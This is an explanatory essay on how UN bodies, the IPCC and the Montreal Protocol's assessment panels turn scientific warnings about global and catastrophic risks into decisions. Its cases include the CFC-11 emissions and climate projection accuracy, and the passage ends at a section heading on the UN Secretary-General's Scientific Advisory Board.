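# How international bodies use scientific advice, risk reports and foresight to govern long-term and catastrophic risks

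## What the instruments are and how a warning reaches a decision

No government can deal alone with a thinning ozone layer, a new virus or an asteroid on course for Earth, so governments rely partly on international bodies, above all the United Nations (UN), to spot such dangers early and organise a response. These bodies use three kinds of instrument to look ahead: scientific advice, global risk reports and strategic foresight.

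The most formal kind of scientific advice is the scientific assessment, in which appointed experts give decision-makers a structured, written judgement of what existing research shows. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), for example, has published assessments of global warming since 1990. A global risk report compares and ranks many dangers, often using a survey of how likely or severe people think each one is. The World Economic Forum, a Swiss foundation known for its yearly meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, publishes one every year.

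Strategic foresight is the organised exploration of several possible futures to make better choices now, rather than to predict which one will happen. Planners in a health ministry might write two scenarios (detailed descriptions of possible futures), one in which antibiotics still work in 2045 and one in which most have failed, and check whether their hospital plans would work in both. Foresight teams also do horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of developments that may matter later.

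In UN usage, a global risk is an uncertain event or condition that would significantly harm a large portion of humanity and the planet. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of death or damage on a worldwide scale, up to the collapse of civilisation or human extinction. A deep worldwide recession could meet the first definition but fall far short of the second. The boundaries between these categories are still imprecise. In *Our Common Agenda* (2021), UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for work to define extreme, catastrophic and existential risks better, and argued that governments should not wait for agreed definitions before acting.

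### Who can decide what

People who identify a danger may not have the power to act on it. In the UN system, that power belongs almost entirely to member states, the governments that belong to an international body and make its formal decisions. The United Nations Charter, the UN's 1945 founding treaty, sets out the main bodies through which they use this power. Treaty conferences mostly follow their own rules.

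| Body | Members | What it can do about a danger | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | All 193 member states, one vote each | Debate it, start studies, recommend measures, approve the UN budget | Its recommendations do not bind governments |
| Security Council | 15 states, five of them permanent | Order measures that every member state must carry out, including sanctions and force | Any permanent member can block a decision |
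| Secretary-General | One official, with a staff | Alert the Security Council, seek advice, publish reports | Cannot commit any government |
| Specialised agencies, such as the World Health Organization | Their own member governments | Act within their own founding agreements | The UN can only recommend how they should coordinate |
| Treaty conferences | Governments negotiating or belonging to a treaty | Agree new obligations | As a rule, only consenting states are bound |

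The Assembly has little power over governments except on money. Member states must pay the share of the UN's expenses that the Assembly assigns them, and a government that falls two full years behind normally loses its vote. The Assembly can therefore fund a panel or a monitoring office even when it cannot make governments heed the findings.

The Security Council has far stronger powers but much more trouble using them. The United Nations Charter lets its members decide what counts as a threat to the peace, so a pandemic or a misused technology could count. But a substantive decision needs nine votes, and China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto it. All five have nuclear weapons, so governments that could start a nuclear war can also block a binding Council decision about it.

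Article 99 of the UN Charter allows the Secretary-General to warn the Security Council about any matter that he or she believes may threaten international peace and security. The Council's members do not have to act on the warning.

Treaty conferences are another way to make binding rules. Governments negotiate a text that binds only the states that choose to join, and those states meet again to tighten or extend it. UN bodies can start the process. For example, the Economic and Social Council, a group of 54 member states, may draft conventions and call conferences.

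Most advisory bodies can only inform. The Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board is a typical example. Its job is to give expert advice to the Secretary-General and other senior UN leaders, according to UNDP, the UN's development programme. The Secretary-General cannot compel a government either, so the board's members are two steps away from most of the decisions that matter.

### From danger to action

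Seven steps separate a danger from an effective response, and a warning can fail at any of them.

1. Detect. Somebody has to notice the danger. This fails where nobody is monitoring, or where one office holds the knowledge that another lacks. UNDP calls the UN's use of science fragmented, siloed and reactive.
2. Assess. Experts judge how likely and how bad the harm could be. They may get the science wrong, or get it right and answer a question that no decision-maker has.
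3. Warn. The finding has to reach people who can act on it while they still have a choice to make. A warning can come too early as well as too late, before anyone has the issue on their agenda.
4. Decide. Governments choose what to do, and they often resist new information. Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, give three reasons: officials may already be committed to their goals and plans, may think the issue beneath their attention, or may believe that other governments respond only to power.
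5. Fund. A decision without money changes little. Guterres complained in 2021 that unpredictable payments had undermined the UN's efforts to carry out its mandates.
6. Act. Governments and agencies have to do what they agreed. In 1945 member states undertook to make armed forces available to the Security Council under special agreements, to be negotiated "as soon as possible". They have never concluded one.
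7. Review. Somebody has to check whether the warning was right and whether the response worked. Where nobody does, the next panel repeats the last one's mistakes.

Political decisions seldom follow this order. Clark and colleagues contrast two pictures of how officials use information. In one, officials know what they want, ask scientists clear questions and choose the best option from the answers. In the other, they are short of time and attention, settle for what is good enough, and act when a problem, a workable solution and a favourable political moment coincide. The second picture fits large international problems better, and it allows for an assessment to go unused for years and then suddenly matter. The seven steps are useful mainly for finding where a warning failed, because a government that never received it needs a different remedy from one that received it but would not pay to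 act on it.

### Why officials heed some experts and ignore others

Much of the research on how information influences decisions comes from studies of environmental assessments. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) concluded that information influences decisions only when its users find it credible, relevant and legitimate. Credible information meets users' standards of scientific soundness and comes from sources they trust. Relevant information (the paper's term is "salient") bears on a choice users face, when they face it. Information is legitimate when users consider the process behind it fair and believe the experts took their values, concerns and circumstances into account.

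Cash and colleagues build up the three qualities from a simple case in which one scientist advises one official, and the only difficulty is whether the scientist knows what the official needs to know. If a second scientist disagrees with the first, the official must also decide whom to believe. If a second official has different interests, both officials begin to ask who framed the problem and whose options were considered. An international assessment involves hundreds of scientists and nearly two hundred governments, so all three difficulties arise together.

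The Global Biodiversity Assessment is the standard example of a credible report that its readers did not want. The UN Environment Programme presented it in November 1995 to the governments that had joined the Convention on Biological Diversity. It was over 1,000 pages long and drew on more than 1,500 scientists, according to Cash and Clark (2001), in *From science to policy*. The governments had little interest in the questions the scientists had chosen and largely ignored the answers. The early IPCC instead had trouble with legitimacy, because participants from developing countries objected that the process included too few of their scientists and too little of their perspective.

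Improving one quality can weaken another. If officials help choose the questions, the answers become more relevant, but outsiders may suspect that politics has shaped the science. Scientists who exclude officials to protect their own credibility lose touch with the choices those officials face. Inviting more countries and groups makes the process fairer, but the larger group may reframe the problem until it no longer matches what any one user has to decide. The qualities sometimes strengthen each other, as when local participants bring knowledge that outside experts lacked.

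Clark and colleagues add that a report's credibility, relevance and legitimacy depend on who is using it, so the same report can influence one government and not another. In one of their case studies, Frank Biermann tried to explain why international reports on climate and biodiversity had far less influence in India than in richer countries.

This work rests on case studies, nearly all of them environmental, and Clark and colleagues offered their conclusions as propositions for others to test. A minimum of all three qualities appeared to them necessary for influence, but not sufficient. *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)*, based on more than seventy interviews with policy-makers in the urban water sector, argues that the three qualities mostly reflect scientists' own view. The interviews pointed to applicability, comprehensiveness, timing and accessibility.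 Part of the disagreement is about labels, since Cash and colleagues already treat bad timing as a failure of relevance. Legitimacy is missing from the interview findings, and the setting probably matters here. A city water manager can use a good study without asking who was on the panel, but a government about to accept burdensome obligations alongside its rivals is likely to ask.

### The proposals of 2021 and the Pact of 2024

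On the UN's seventy-fifth anniversary in 2020, member states asked Guterres for recommendations on their common challenges. He responded in September 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, with *Our Common Agenda*, which proposed new measures for nearly every stage from identifying a danger to acting on it. He would re-establish a Scientific Advisory Board and create a Futures Lab to strengthen the UN's capacity for foresight. The lab would also help prepare a Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report for member states every five years. An Emergency Platform would be used when a danger became a crisis.

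The platform was the boldest of the four. Guterres wanted a trigger, a threshold agreed in advance that starts a defined action once crossed, rather than a new standing institution. Any large enough crisis, whatever its kind, would automatically bring together leaders from governments, UN bodies, international banks, business, civil society and research. The terms of reference would set the criteria for switching the platform on and off, and regular exercises would test it.

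The four proposals would require very different things of governments. A Secretary-General can take advice and publish reports without asking states to give anything up. An automatic response to a crisis would affect states' control over when the UN acts, and on this Guterres proposed only "to work with Member States". In the same United Nations report, he acknowledged that any decision about the UN's intergovernmental bodies was up to member states.

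They answered at the Summit of the Future in September 2024, a year later than he had suggested. The summit produced the United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), which has a main text with 56 actions, on subjects from hunger to Security Council reform, and two annexes. The General Assembly adopted it as a resolution, so it carries political weight but not the force of a treaty.

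Governments agreed on many aims for foresight but few mechanisms to achieve them. They wrote of "rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make", and resolved to make international institutions better able to anticipate risks and act early, and to improve the UN's capacity for strategic foresight. They only "took note" of the Scientific Advisory Board, which Guterres had by then set up. In diplomatic language, this means acknowledging something without endorsing it. The Emergency Platform does not appear in Action 54, the part of the Pact on "complex global shocks", where governments asked the Secretary-General only to consider ways of strengthening the UN's response within existing authorities. The proposals were thus weakened most where they would have committed governments in advance.

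*Global Governance Innovation Report 2026* (Ponzio, Snyder and colleagues, 2026), from the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, finds slow but steady progress since then on several of the Pact's main goals, while resources and political support for international organisations are declining fast. High-level reviews of the Pact and its annexes are due by September 2028.

### Judging whether an instrument worked

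Two questions apply to every case. Did the instrument anticipate the danger? And did it change a decision?

Dated documents can largely answer the first question, and where forecasters gave probabilities, anyone can score the forecasts against events. The second question is much harder. Clark and colleagues began by defining influence as leading governments and others to adopt policies and behaviour they would not otherwise have adopted. They soon found this too narrow, because an assessment may first change who takes part in a debate, what they believe or how they describe the problem, and policy may follow only years later. Their wider definition includes these slow effects, but it also makes influence easier to claim.

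Both definitions require comparing what happened with what would have happened without the warning, which nobody can observe. Other things also change at the same time. For example, assessments of acid rain gained influence in Central and Eastern Europe, but Stacy VanDeveer, who studied the case for Clark and colleagues, attributed this largely to changes in the region's wider politics rather than in the assessments. Looking only at the reports and the policies that followed would have given the scientists too much credit.

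The rarity of catastrophes also makes it hard to tell whether a measure against them works. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, and governments, after a warning, adopt a measure that cuts the chance to 0.1 per cent. The probability of thirty years without the catastrophe is about 74 per cent without the measure (0.99 to the power of 30) and about 97 per cent with it. Thirty quiet years are therefore only about 1.3 times as likely with the measure as without it, which makes them very weak evidence of a tenfold reduction in risk.

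A successful warning can also remove the evidence that it was right. If officials believe it and prevent the harm, the record looks the same as it would after a false alarm. Judging warnings by whether the predicted disaster happened would therefore favour ignored warnings, which achieved nothing, over those that officials heeded. Evaluators can instead check the experts' forecast of what would happen without action against measurements of the danger itself.

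Local cases sometimes offer a comparison group. Anthony Patt, another contributor to the work of Clark and colleagues, could ask why some farmers in Zimbabwe used rainfall forecasts in their planting decisions while others did not. Global dangers such as ozone depletion offer no such comparison, so the evidence has to come from the sequence of events: what officials knew and when, whether they changed position after a warning, whether funding or legal changes followed, and whether some other pressure explains the timing just as well.

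## The ozone and climate assessments

Governments have relied on regular scientific assessments of ozone depletion and climate change for more than thirty years, with very different results. They have phased out 99.5 per cent of the chemicals that destroy ozone, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the ozone treaties. But yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60 per cent higher than in 1990, when the IPCC published its first report. The difference may be because ozone scientists had a better way to influence decisions, or because ozone depletion was an easier problem to solve.

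### How the ozone treaty ties advice to decisions

Ozone in the stratosphere, the layer of air roughly 10 to 50 kilometres up, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers once put in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, drift into the stratosphere, break apart and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described the danger in 1974. In 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone above their station was thinning sharply every spring, which no existing model had predicted.

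Two years later, with the cause of this "ozone hole" still in dispute, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. Industrialised countries were to cut their production and use of CFCs in steps, reaching half the 1986 level by the end of the 1990s. Under the original terms, which the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018) reproduces, the last cut would take effect unless governments cancelled it by a two-thirds vote of countries that together accounted for two-thirds of consumption. They had to consider the latest assessments before doing so.

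The treaty also requires governments to assess whether its controls are adequate "at least every four years" from 1990 onwards, according to the text in *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). They must first convene expert panels, of which there are three. The Scientific Assessment Panel reports on the ozone layer and the gases that affect it. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies what extra ultraviolet radiation does to people, crops and ecosystems. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel works out which substitutes exist, what they cost and which uses still need an exemption. Many of its members come from the industries concerned.

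Governments help choose the questions, but scientists write the answers. For the 2026 round, governments discussed where the panels should focus at their meeting in October 2023, as IISD's *ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges* records. The timetable published by NOAA, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, gave the science panel's authors until the end of January 2026 for their second drafts, followed by outside review in April. The scientists then met in Geneva in July to settle the executive summary, which was due in September. Governments would therefore have it before their yearly meeting in November. The panel's leaders need not wait for the next full assessment to report something urgent, because they can also raise new findings at these yearly meetings, according to WMO's *Ozone Assessment Panel Meeting* (2026). (WMO is the World Meteorological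 Organization, the UN's weather agency.)

Governments can act on the findings through an unusual procedure called adjustment, which lets them tighten the limits on any chemical the Protocol already lists without negotiating or ratifying a new agreement. They try for consensus first. If they fail, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The new limits take effect about six months after formal notification and bind every member, including those that voted against them.

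Governments used the procedure almost at once. In 1989 the technology panel concluded that industry could stop making nearly all CFCs by 2000, and the science panel confirmed that halving production would not save the ozone layer. In London in 1990, governments replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992, they moved the date for industrialised countries forward to 1996. According to the UN's *Handbook Montreal Protocol Ozone*, both meetings acted under the adjustment clause. Governments also use the clause for smaller corrections. The treaty gives each chemical a number for how much ozone it destroys compared with a standard CFC, and the *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* lowered the number for methyl bromide, a pesticide, from 0.7 to 0.6.

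Adding a new chemical to the treaty requires an amendment rather than an adjustment, and an amendment binds only the governments that ratify it. In 2016, for example, governments adopted the Kigali Amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many products. HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, although they do not destroy ozone.

### A banned gas that came back

The clearest example of a scientific finding leading to an effective response concerns CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam. By 2010 governments were reporting almost no production anywhere. Old foam and refrigerators still leaked some, but the leaks should have shrunk each year, and the gas's concentration in the air should have kept falling.

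Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *An Unexpected and Persistent Increase in Global Emissions of Ozone-Depleting CFC-11* (2018) that the concentration of CFC-11 in air samples from remote sites fell only about half as fast after 2012 as in the decade before. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent. A change in winds could have explained part of the slowdown, so they also compared the two hemispheres. The difference in concentration between north and south had widened, which pointed to a new northern source, and other measurements suggested it was in eastern Asia. They concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 in breach of the Montreal Protocol.

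In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that foam makers in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11. In November governments asked the science and technology panels for a full account. Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase in emissions to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces (*Increase in CFC-11 Emissions from Eastern China Based on Atmospheric Observations*, 2019). Chinese authorities inspected foam makers, shut illegal workshops and prosecuted some of the owners.

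In *A Decline in Global CFC-11 Emissions during 2018–2019* (2021), Montzka and colleagues estimated that the world emitted about 52,000 tonnes of CFC-11 in 2019, some 18,000 tonnes less than in 2018 and about the same as before the illegal production began. Emissions had been high for at least five years, then fell by a quarter within about a year of their exposure. It is hard to think of another cause with the same timing, so this is strong evidence that the warning changed behaviour.

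The four-yearly assessment deserves only part of the credit. The first finding came from a long-running monitoring network, and the campaigners who named the foam makers worked outside the treaty. The treaty provided the ban that was being violated and a yearly meeting where other governments could ask China about it. Researchers could locate the source because two stations happened to be downwind of it, and large parts of the world have no such station. Even in this case, it took about five years to notice the problem.

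Governments had a chance to repair that weakness at their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, but did not. They discussed new monitoring stations, especially in the Global South, but could not agree on matters such as arrangements for host countries, the Ozone Secretariat reports. They also discussed HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas that chemical plants produce as a by-product. The air contains more of it than governments' reports can account for. Governments encouraged one another to share measurements voluntarily and asked the science panel for further analysis. Nobody has yet identified who is responsible for the excess and ended it, as was done in the similar case of CFC-11.

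### Recovery dates and unfinished business

According to the 2022 assessment, ozone should return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, which gives these dates, also reports that ozone-destroying chemicals above the Antarctic have fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to their level before the ozone hole appeared.

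The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to the trend. The 2025 hole was unusually small, with a peak ozone deficit of 36.7 million tons, against an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010 (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributed this to a strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that keeps cold air over Antarctica. The atmospheric scientist Paul Newman estimated that the 2026 hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if levels of ozone-depleting chemicals had stayed at their 2000 peak. Scientists understand the chemistry well enough to calculate what would have happened without the treaty, which makes ozone depletion easier to evaluate than most global dangers.

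Newer research suggests that recovery could take longer. The Protocol exempts feedstocks, chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because governments assumed that only about 0.5 per cent escaped. Reimann, Western and colleagues argue in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (2026) that feedstock emissions are now holding back recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that these emissions and debris from spacecraft could together delay full restoration by up to a decade, towards the 2070s.

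The panels warned of this. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes that the 2022 assessment found feedstock emissions were larger than expected. Governments considered a decision on feedstocks in November 2025 but postponed it, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

Funding also falls short of the technology panel's advice. The Multilateral Fund pays for developing countries to switch to safer chemicals. The panel estimated that the fund would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), a news report from the Kigali talks. Governments agreed on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years, which is a little over half of the panel's lowest figure. The treaty requires governments to hear the panel's advice on funding but lets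 them negotiate the amount.

### How the IPCC makes a report

Commentators often compare the UN's new scientific panel on AI to the IPCC, which does no research of its own. The IPCC's members are 195 governments, and its authors are mostly unpaid scientists who assess published work. A full assessment takes five to seven years. One working group covers the physical science, a second covers the effects of warming and how to adapt, and a third covers ways to cut emissions. A synthesis report then combines their findings.

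Each report begins with scoping, in which experts meet to draft an outline and governments amend and agree it chapter by chapter. Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, and the IPCC's elected scientific leaders choose among them for expertise and regional balance. The authors write a first draft, which any qualified expert may review. Experts and governments then review the second draft, together with a draft summary for policymakers. Review editors check that the authors have dealt with every comment. For the 2021 physical science report, 234 authors drew on more than 14,000 papers and received 78,007 comments.

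The last step is line-by-line approval, in which governments agree on every sentence of the summary before the IPCC publishes it. Delegates meet for a week or more, with the authors present, and review the text one sentence at a time. Any delegation may object or propose new wording, and the chair sends the hardest disputes to smaller groups. The authors can refuse a change that contradicts the underlying chapters. Governments accept those chapters, which often run to thousands of pages, without negotiating the wording.

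| | Ozone science panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Who shapes the questions | Governments, about three years ahead | Governments, by agreeing the outline |
| Who settles the summary | Scientists | Governments and scientists, line by line |
| Who studies practical remedies | A separate technology panel, which advises on specific uses and costs | A working group, which may compare policies but not recommend any |
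| What governments can do with the findings | Tighten existing limits, by vote if necessary | Negotiate by consensus under separate climate treaties |

### What line-by-line approval gains and costs

A government finds it harder to dispute the science later when its own delegates have approved the wording. The IPCC uses this approval to seek legitimacy among countries with opposed interests and to give climate negotiators a shared set of facts. Delegates also catch sentences that would confuse a reader without scientific training.

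Approving a report's summary commits governments to its findings less firmly than it appears to. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of warming, which they had requested. Two months later, at climate talks in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report and would agree only to take note of it.

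Government approval does the most harm where a finding bears on who should pay or act. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist, led the chapter on international cooperation in the fifth assessment. He wrote in an open letter, *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014), that governments at a session in Berlin would accept his part of the summary only once the authors had deleted almost three-quarters of the text. At the same meeting, delegates removed charts that sorted countries' emissions by income, because middle-income countries feared that rivals would use the charts to demand larger cuts. The material remained in the full report, which few ministers read.

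Stavins had good reason to be annoyed, but his experience was not typical. *A Multistage Crucible of Revision and Approval Shapes IPCC Policymaker Summaries* (Katharine Mach and colleagues, 2016) compared successive drafts of the summaries from the same assessment. They grew by 17 to 53 per cent during government review and approval, so governments mostly add words. A longer and more heavily qualified summary also has drawbacks, but that is a different problem from censorship.

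There is no way to test whether governments would have trusted the IPCC less without government approval of its reports, but the ozone assessments show that a report can change policy without such approval. The scientists who write them settle the wording among themselves, and governments have repeatedly acted on the results. But most of those governments had less at stake over ozone than over climate, and oil exporters might well have rejected a climate report written on the same terms.

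### How well the climate projections have done

In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with the warming that followed. Four of the projections came from IPCC reports. Ten of the 17 matched the observed rate of warming, within the margins of error.

A projection can be wrong because the model responds wrongly to greenhouse gases or because its users misjudge how much gas people will emit. To separate the two, the team compared warming with the change in the Earth's energy balance that each projection assumed. On this measure, 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations. A well-known 1988 projection by James Hansen of NASA, the US space agency, showed warming about 50 per cent too fast, largely because it assumed more methane and CFC-like gases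 than people went on to emit. Emissions were lower than assumed partly because of the Montreal Protocol.

The corrected score is the fairer test of the physics, since climate scientists do not claim to know what governments will do about emissions. But an official deciding how high to build a sea wall needs the actual temperature, so the score of 10 out of 17 better reflects how useful past advice was to planners. Global average temperature is also one of the easier quantities to project, much easier than regional rainfall or the behaviour of an ice sheet.

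Keynyn Brysse and colleagues argued in *Climate Change Prediction* (2013) that scientists tend to understate such harder risks. They reviewed published comparisons of predictions with observations and found several underestimates, especially in the IPCC's physical science reports. For instance, sea level had risen by about 3.3 millimetres a year since the early 1990s, while the IPCC's central projection was less than 2. They also examined how scientists had reached particular judgements, including one on Arctic ozone loss. They called the tendency to understate risks "erring on the side of least drama" and attributed it to a scientific culture that values restraint and punishes false alarms more than failures to warn.

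The IPCC's 2007 report shows how this can happen unintentionally. Its scientists could not agree on how fast the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica might slide into the sea, so they left any future speeding-up of the ice out of their main figures and explained the omission in the text. Those figures gave a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, and a hurried reader would have taken 59 centimetres as the worst case.

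There are good objections to the general claim. Brysse and colleagues did not draw a random sample of predictions, and errors in the other direction are easy to find. The same 2007 assessment wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. In 2013, the IPCC reported that 111 of 114 model runs had shown more surface warming than occurred from 1998 to 2012. Sea-level projections now look better too. Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating IPCC Projections of Global Sea-Level Change From the Pre-Satellite Era*, compared the central projection from the mid-1990s with the sea-level rise over the following thirty years. The projection was almost 8 centimetres, and satellites measured about 9. However, the total was nearly right partly because errors cancelled out, and the projection underestimated the contribution from ice loss by more than 2 centimetres.

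These tests do not show a general bias towards either alarm or calm. The IPCC has projected average temperature well but has been too cautious about ice. Some of the most dangerous outcomes involve ice, so the underestimates matter more than one would expect from their number.

### The neglect of high warming

Projections that are accurate on average can still leave governments unprepared for the most harmful outcomes. In *Betting on the Best Case* (2021), Florian Jehn and colleagues counted how often IPCC reports mentioned different amounts of warming and compared the counts with estimates of how likely each amount was. The reports mentioned warming of 1.5°C and 2°C far more often than its probability would justify, and warming of 3°C or more far less often. Jehn and others found in *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures* (2022) that the imbalance had grown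 from one assessment to the next.

Counting words is a crude method, because a study that assumes very high emissions covers extreme warming even if it never mentions "4°C". The count for 1.5°C was also bound to rise after governments adopted limits of 1.5°C and 2°C in the Paris Agreement of 2015 and then commissioned a whole report on the lower one. But this partly supports Jehn's complaint, because governments ask for advice relevant to the limits they have adopted, and more extreme warming gets less attention as a result.

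Luke Kemp and colleagues took the argument further in *Climate Endgame* (2022). They noted that policies at the time were projected to bring between 2.1°C and 3.9°C of warming by 2100, and that little research had examined whether warming in the upper part of that range or beyond could cause societies to collapse or even humans to go extinct. They worried less about heat alone than about a chain of failures, in which crop losses, conflict and disease worsen one another and leave a society less able to cope with the next shock. They called for an IPCC special report on catastrophic climate change, which none of the previous 14 had covered.

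Matthew Burgess and colleagues replied in *Catastrophic Climate Risks Should Be Neither Understated nor Overstated* (2022) that researchers had already focused too much on extreme futures, because thousands of studies relied on a scenario in which the world burns far more coal than now seems plausible. Their case against that scenario is strong. Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed the scenarios for the next round of climate modelling, also judged such high emissions implausible, given the falling cost of renewable energy and existing climate policies.

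But even without high emissions, warming may be high if the climate is more sensitive than the central estimate. In 2021 the IPCC judged that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would "likely" warm the planet by 2.5°C to 4°C in the long run. The IPCC uses "likely" to mean a probability of at least 66 per cent, which leaves up to 34 per cent outside the range. If that remainder is split equally between the two sides, the chance of more than 4°C could be as high as 17 per cent. Dropping the coal-heavy scenario does not remove this risk. Kemp and colleagues therefore make the stronger case on whether extreme warming deserves study, though Burgess and colleagues are right that much existing work studied it in an unhelpful way.

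The IPCC has moved somewhat in this direction. Its 2021 report discussed "low-likelihood, high-impact" outcomes and could not rule out a sea-level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 under very high emissions. Governments have agreed that the seventh assessment will include a chapter on abrupt changes and tipping points (thresholds beyond which part of the climate system undergoes a change that is hard to reverse). Both concern the physical climate, and the social breakdown that Kemp and colleagues describe remains much less studied.

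### The seventh assessment and American participation

Governments agreed on the outlines of the three main reports in Hangzhou in February 2025, but not on when to publish the reports. Many wanted all three in time for the 2028 global stocktake, the review of collective progress that the Paris Agreement requires every five years. Others, including India, China and Saudi Arabia, objected that this would rush the work and leave developing countries too little time to take part. Governments failed again to agree on a schedule in Lima in October 2025. By then the IPCC had chosen 664 authors, so scientists began drafting without an agreed deadline. The synthesis report is due in late 2029. If the main reports are not ready for the stocktake, governments will review their progress using findings from the previous assessment, most of them published in 2021 and 2022.

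The United States sent no delegation to Hangzhou, and in January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered its withdrawal from the IPCC and dozens of other international bodies. American scientists can still serve as authors, and a group of US universities has organised nominations in the government's place. The IPCC loses money, staff support and the official participation of the country that has emitted the most carbon dioxide since industrialisation. Approval also serves its purpose less fully, because an absent government has not agreed to the wording.

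American scientists are still involved in the ozone assessment. Two of the four co-chairs of the 2026 edition are from NOAA and NASA, and the other two are from Britain and Rwanda, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). The 55-page executive summary is finished, and the full report is due at the end of 2026. Besides ozone, it covers HFCs and the possible effects of stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere.

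### Was ozone simply the easier problem?

Ozone depletion was in many ways an easier problem than climate change. A few dozen companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and one American firm, DuPont, made about a quarter, while fossil fuels supply around four-fifths of the world's energy. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared the costs and benefits of addressing the two problems for the United States. Official estimates put the Montreal Protocol's costs to the country at $21 billion and its benefits at about $3.6 trillion, mainly from preventing deaths from skin cancer. For the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, one prominent estimate put the costs at $325 billion and the benefits at $12 billion. Such figures depend heavily on how economists value future harm, and the Kyoto estimate would be different today. But they help explain why the United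 States led on the Montreal Protocol and rejected the Kyoto Protocol.

Ease alone, however, does not explain why governments acted when they did. The same few companies made CFCs throughout the decade after 1974, and several countries banned CFCs in spray cans, yet international talks made no progress. In his history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson attributes the later progress partly to better assessments. Rival national reports had let each side pick the conclusions it liked, until a large international assessment in the mid-1980s gave negotiators a common account of the science. The ozone hole was discovered at almost the same time, so it is impossible to say how much the assessment achieved alone.

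Many CFC uses had no proven alternative in 1987, and DuPont had largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely. In Parson's account, the treaty gave companies a reason to look, and the technology panels brought their engineers together to compare what worked. Each report showed that deeper cuts were possible than governments had assumed, and governments then required them. The ozone problem was therefore easy partly because of the way the treaty used advice.

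HFCs allow a closer comparison, since governments have tried to control the same gases under two treaties. The Kyoto Protocol included them from 1997 among several greenhouse gases that industrialised countries could cut in any mix they chose. HFC emissions kept growing. The Montreal Protocol's members added them in 2016, with a separate timetable for each group of countries, help from the Multilateral Fund and the technology panel's advice on alternatives. The 2022 ozone assessment estimated that these controls will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. By 2016 better substitutes had appeared and some manufacturers favoured regulation, but the problem was otherwise the same, which suggests that the ozone treaty's arrangements also make a difference.

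They make much less difference when interests are harder to reconcile. The same well-organised panels advise the same governments on feedstocks, monitoring and the size of the fund, but on all three the governments have postponed a decision, failed to reach one or agreed to far less than the experts advised. IISD reports that in 2023 they also could not agree on the remaining uses of methyl bromide to treat traded goods, even where alternatives exist.

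Ozone depletion was an easier problem than climate change, which probably explains most of the difference in results. The way the ozone treaty uses advice explains how quickly governments tightened its controls once they had begun. Giving the IPCC a technology panel like the ozone treaty's would not have ended the use of coal. The IPCC's reports also go to a weaker decision-making body. Members of the UN climate convention have never agreed on voting rules, so they decide almost everything by consensus, and a handful of governments can block a measure that nearly all the others support.

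## The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board

António Guterres set up the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board in August 2023 to inform UN leaders about breakthroughs in science and technology, as he had proposed in *Our Common Agenda*. The Board mainly advises the Secretary-General and his senior managers, whereas the ozone panels and the IPCC advise governments that meet every year under a treaty and can agree new limits. Its subjects have ranged from deep-sea mining to organisms that do not yet exist, and it can finish a paper in months.

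### Members and powers

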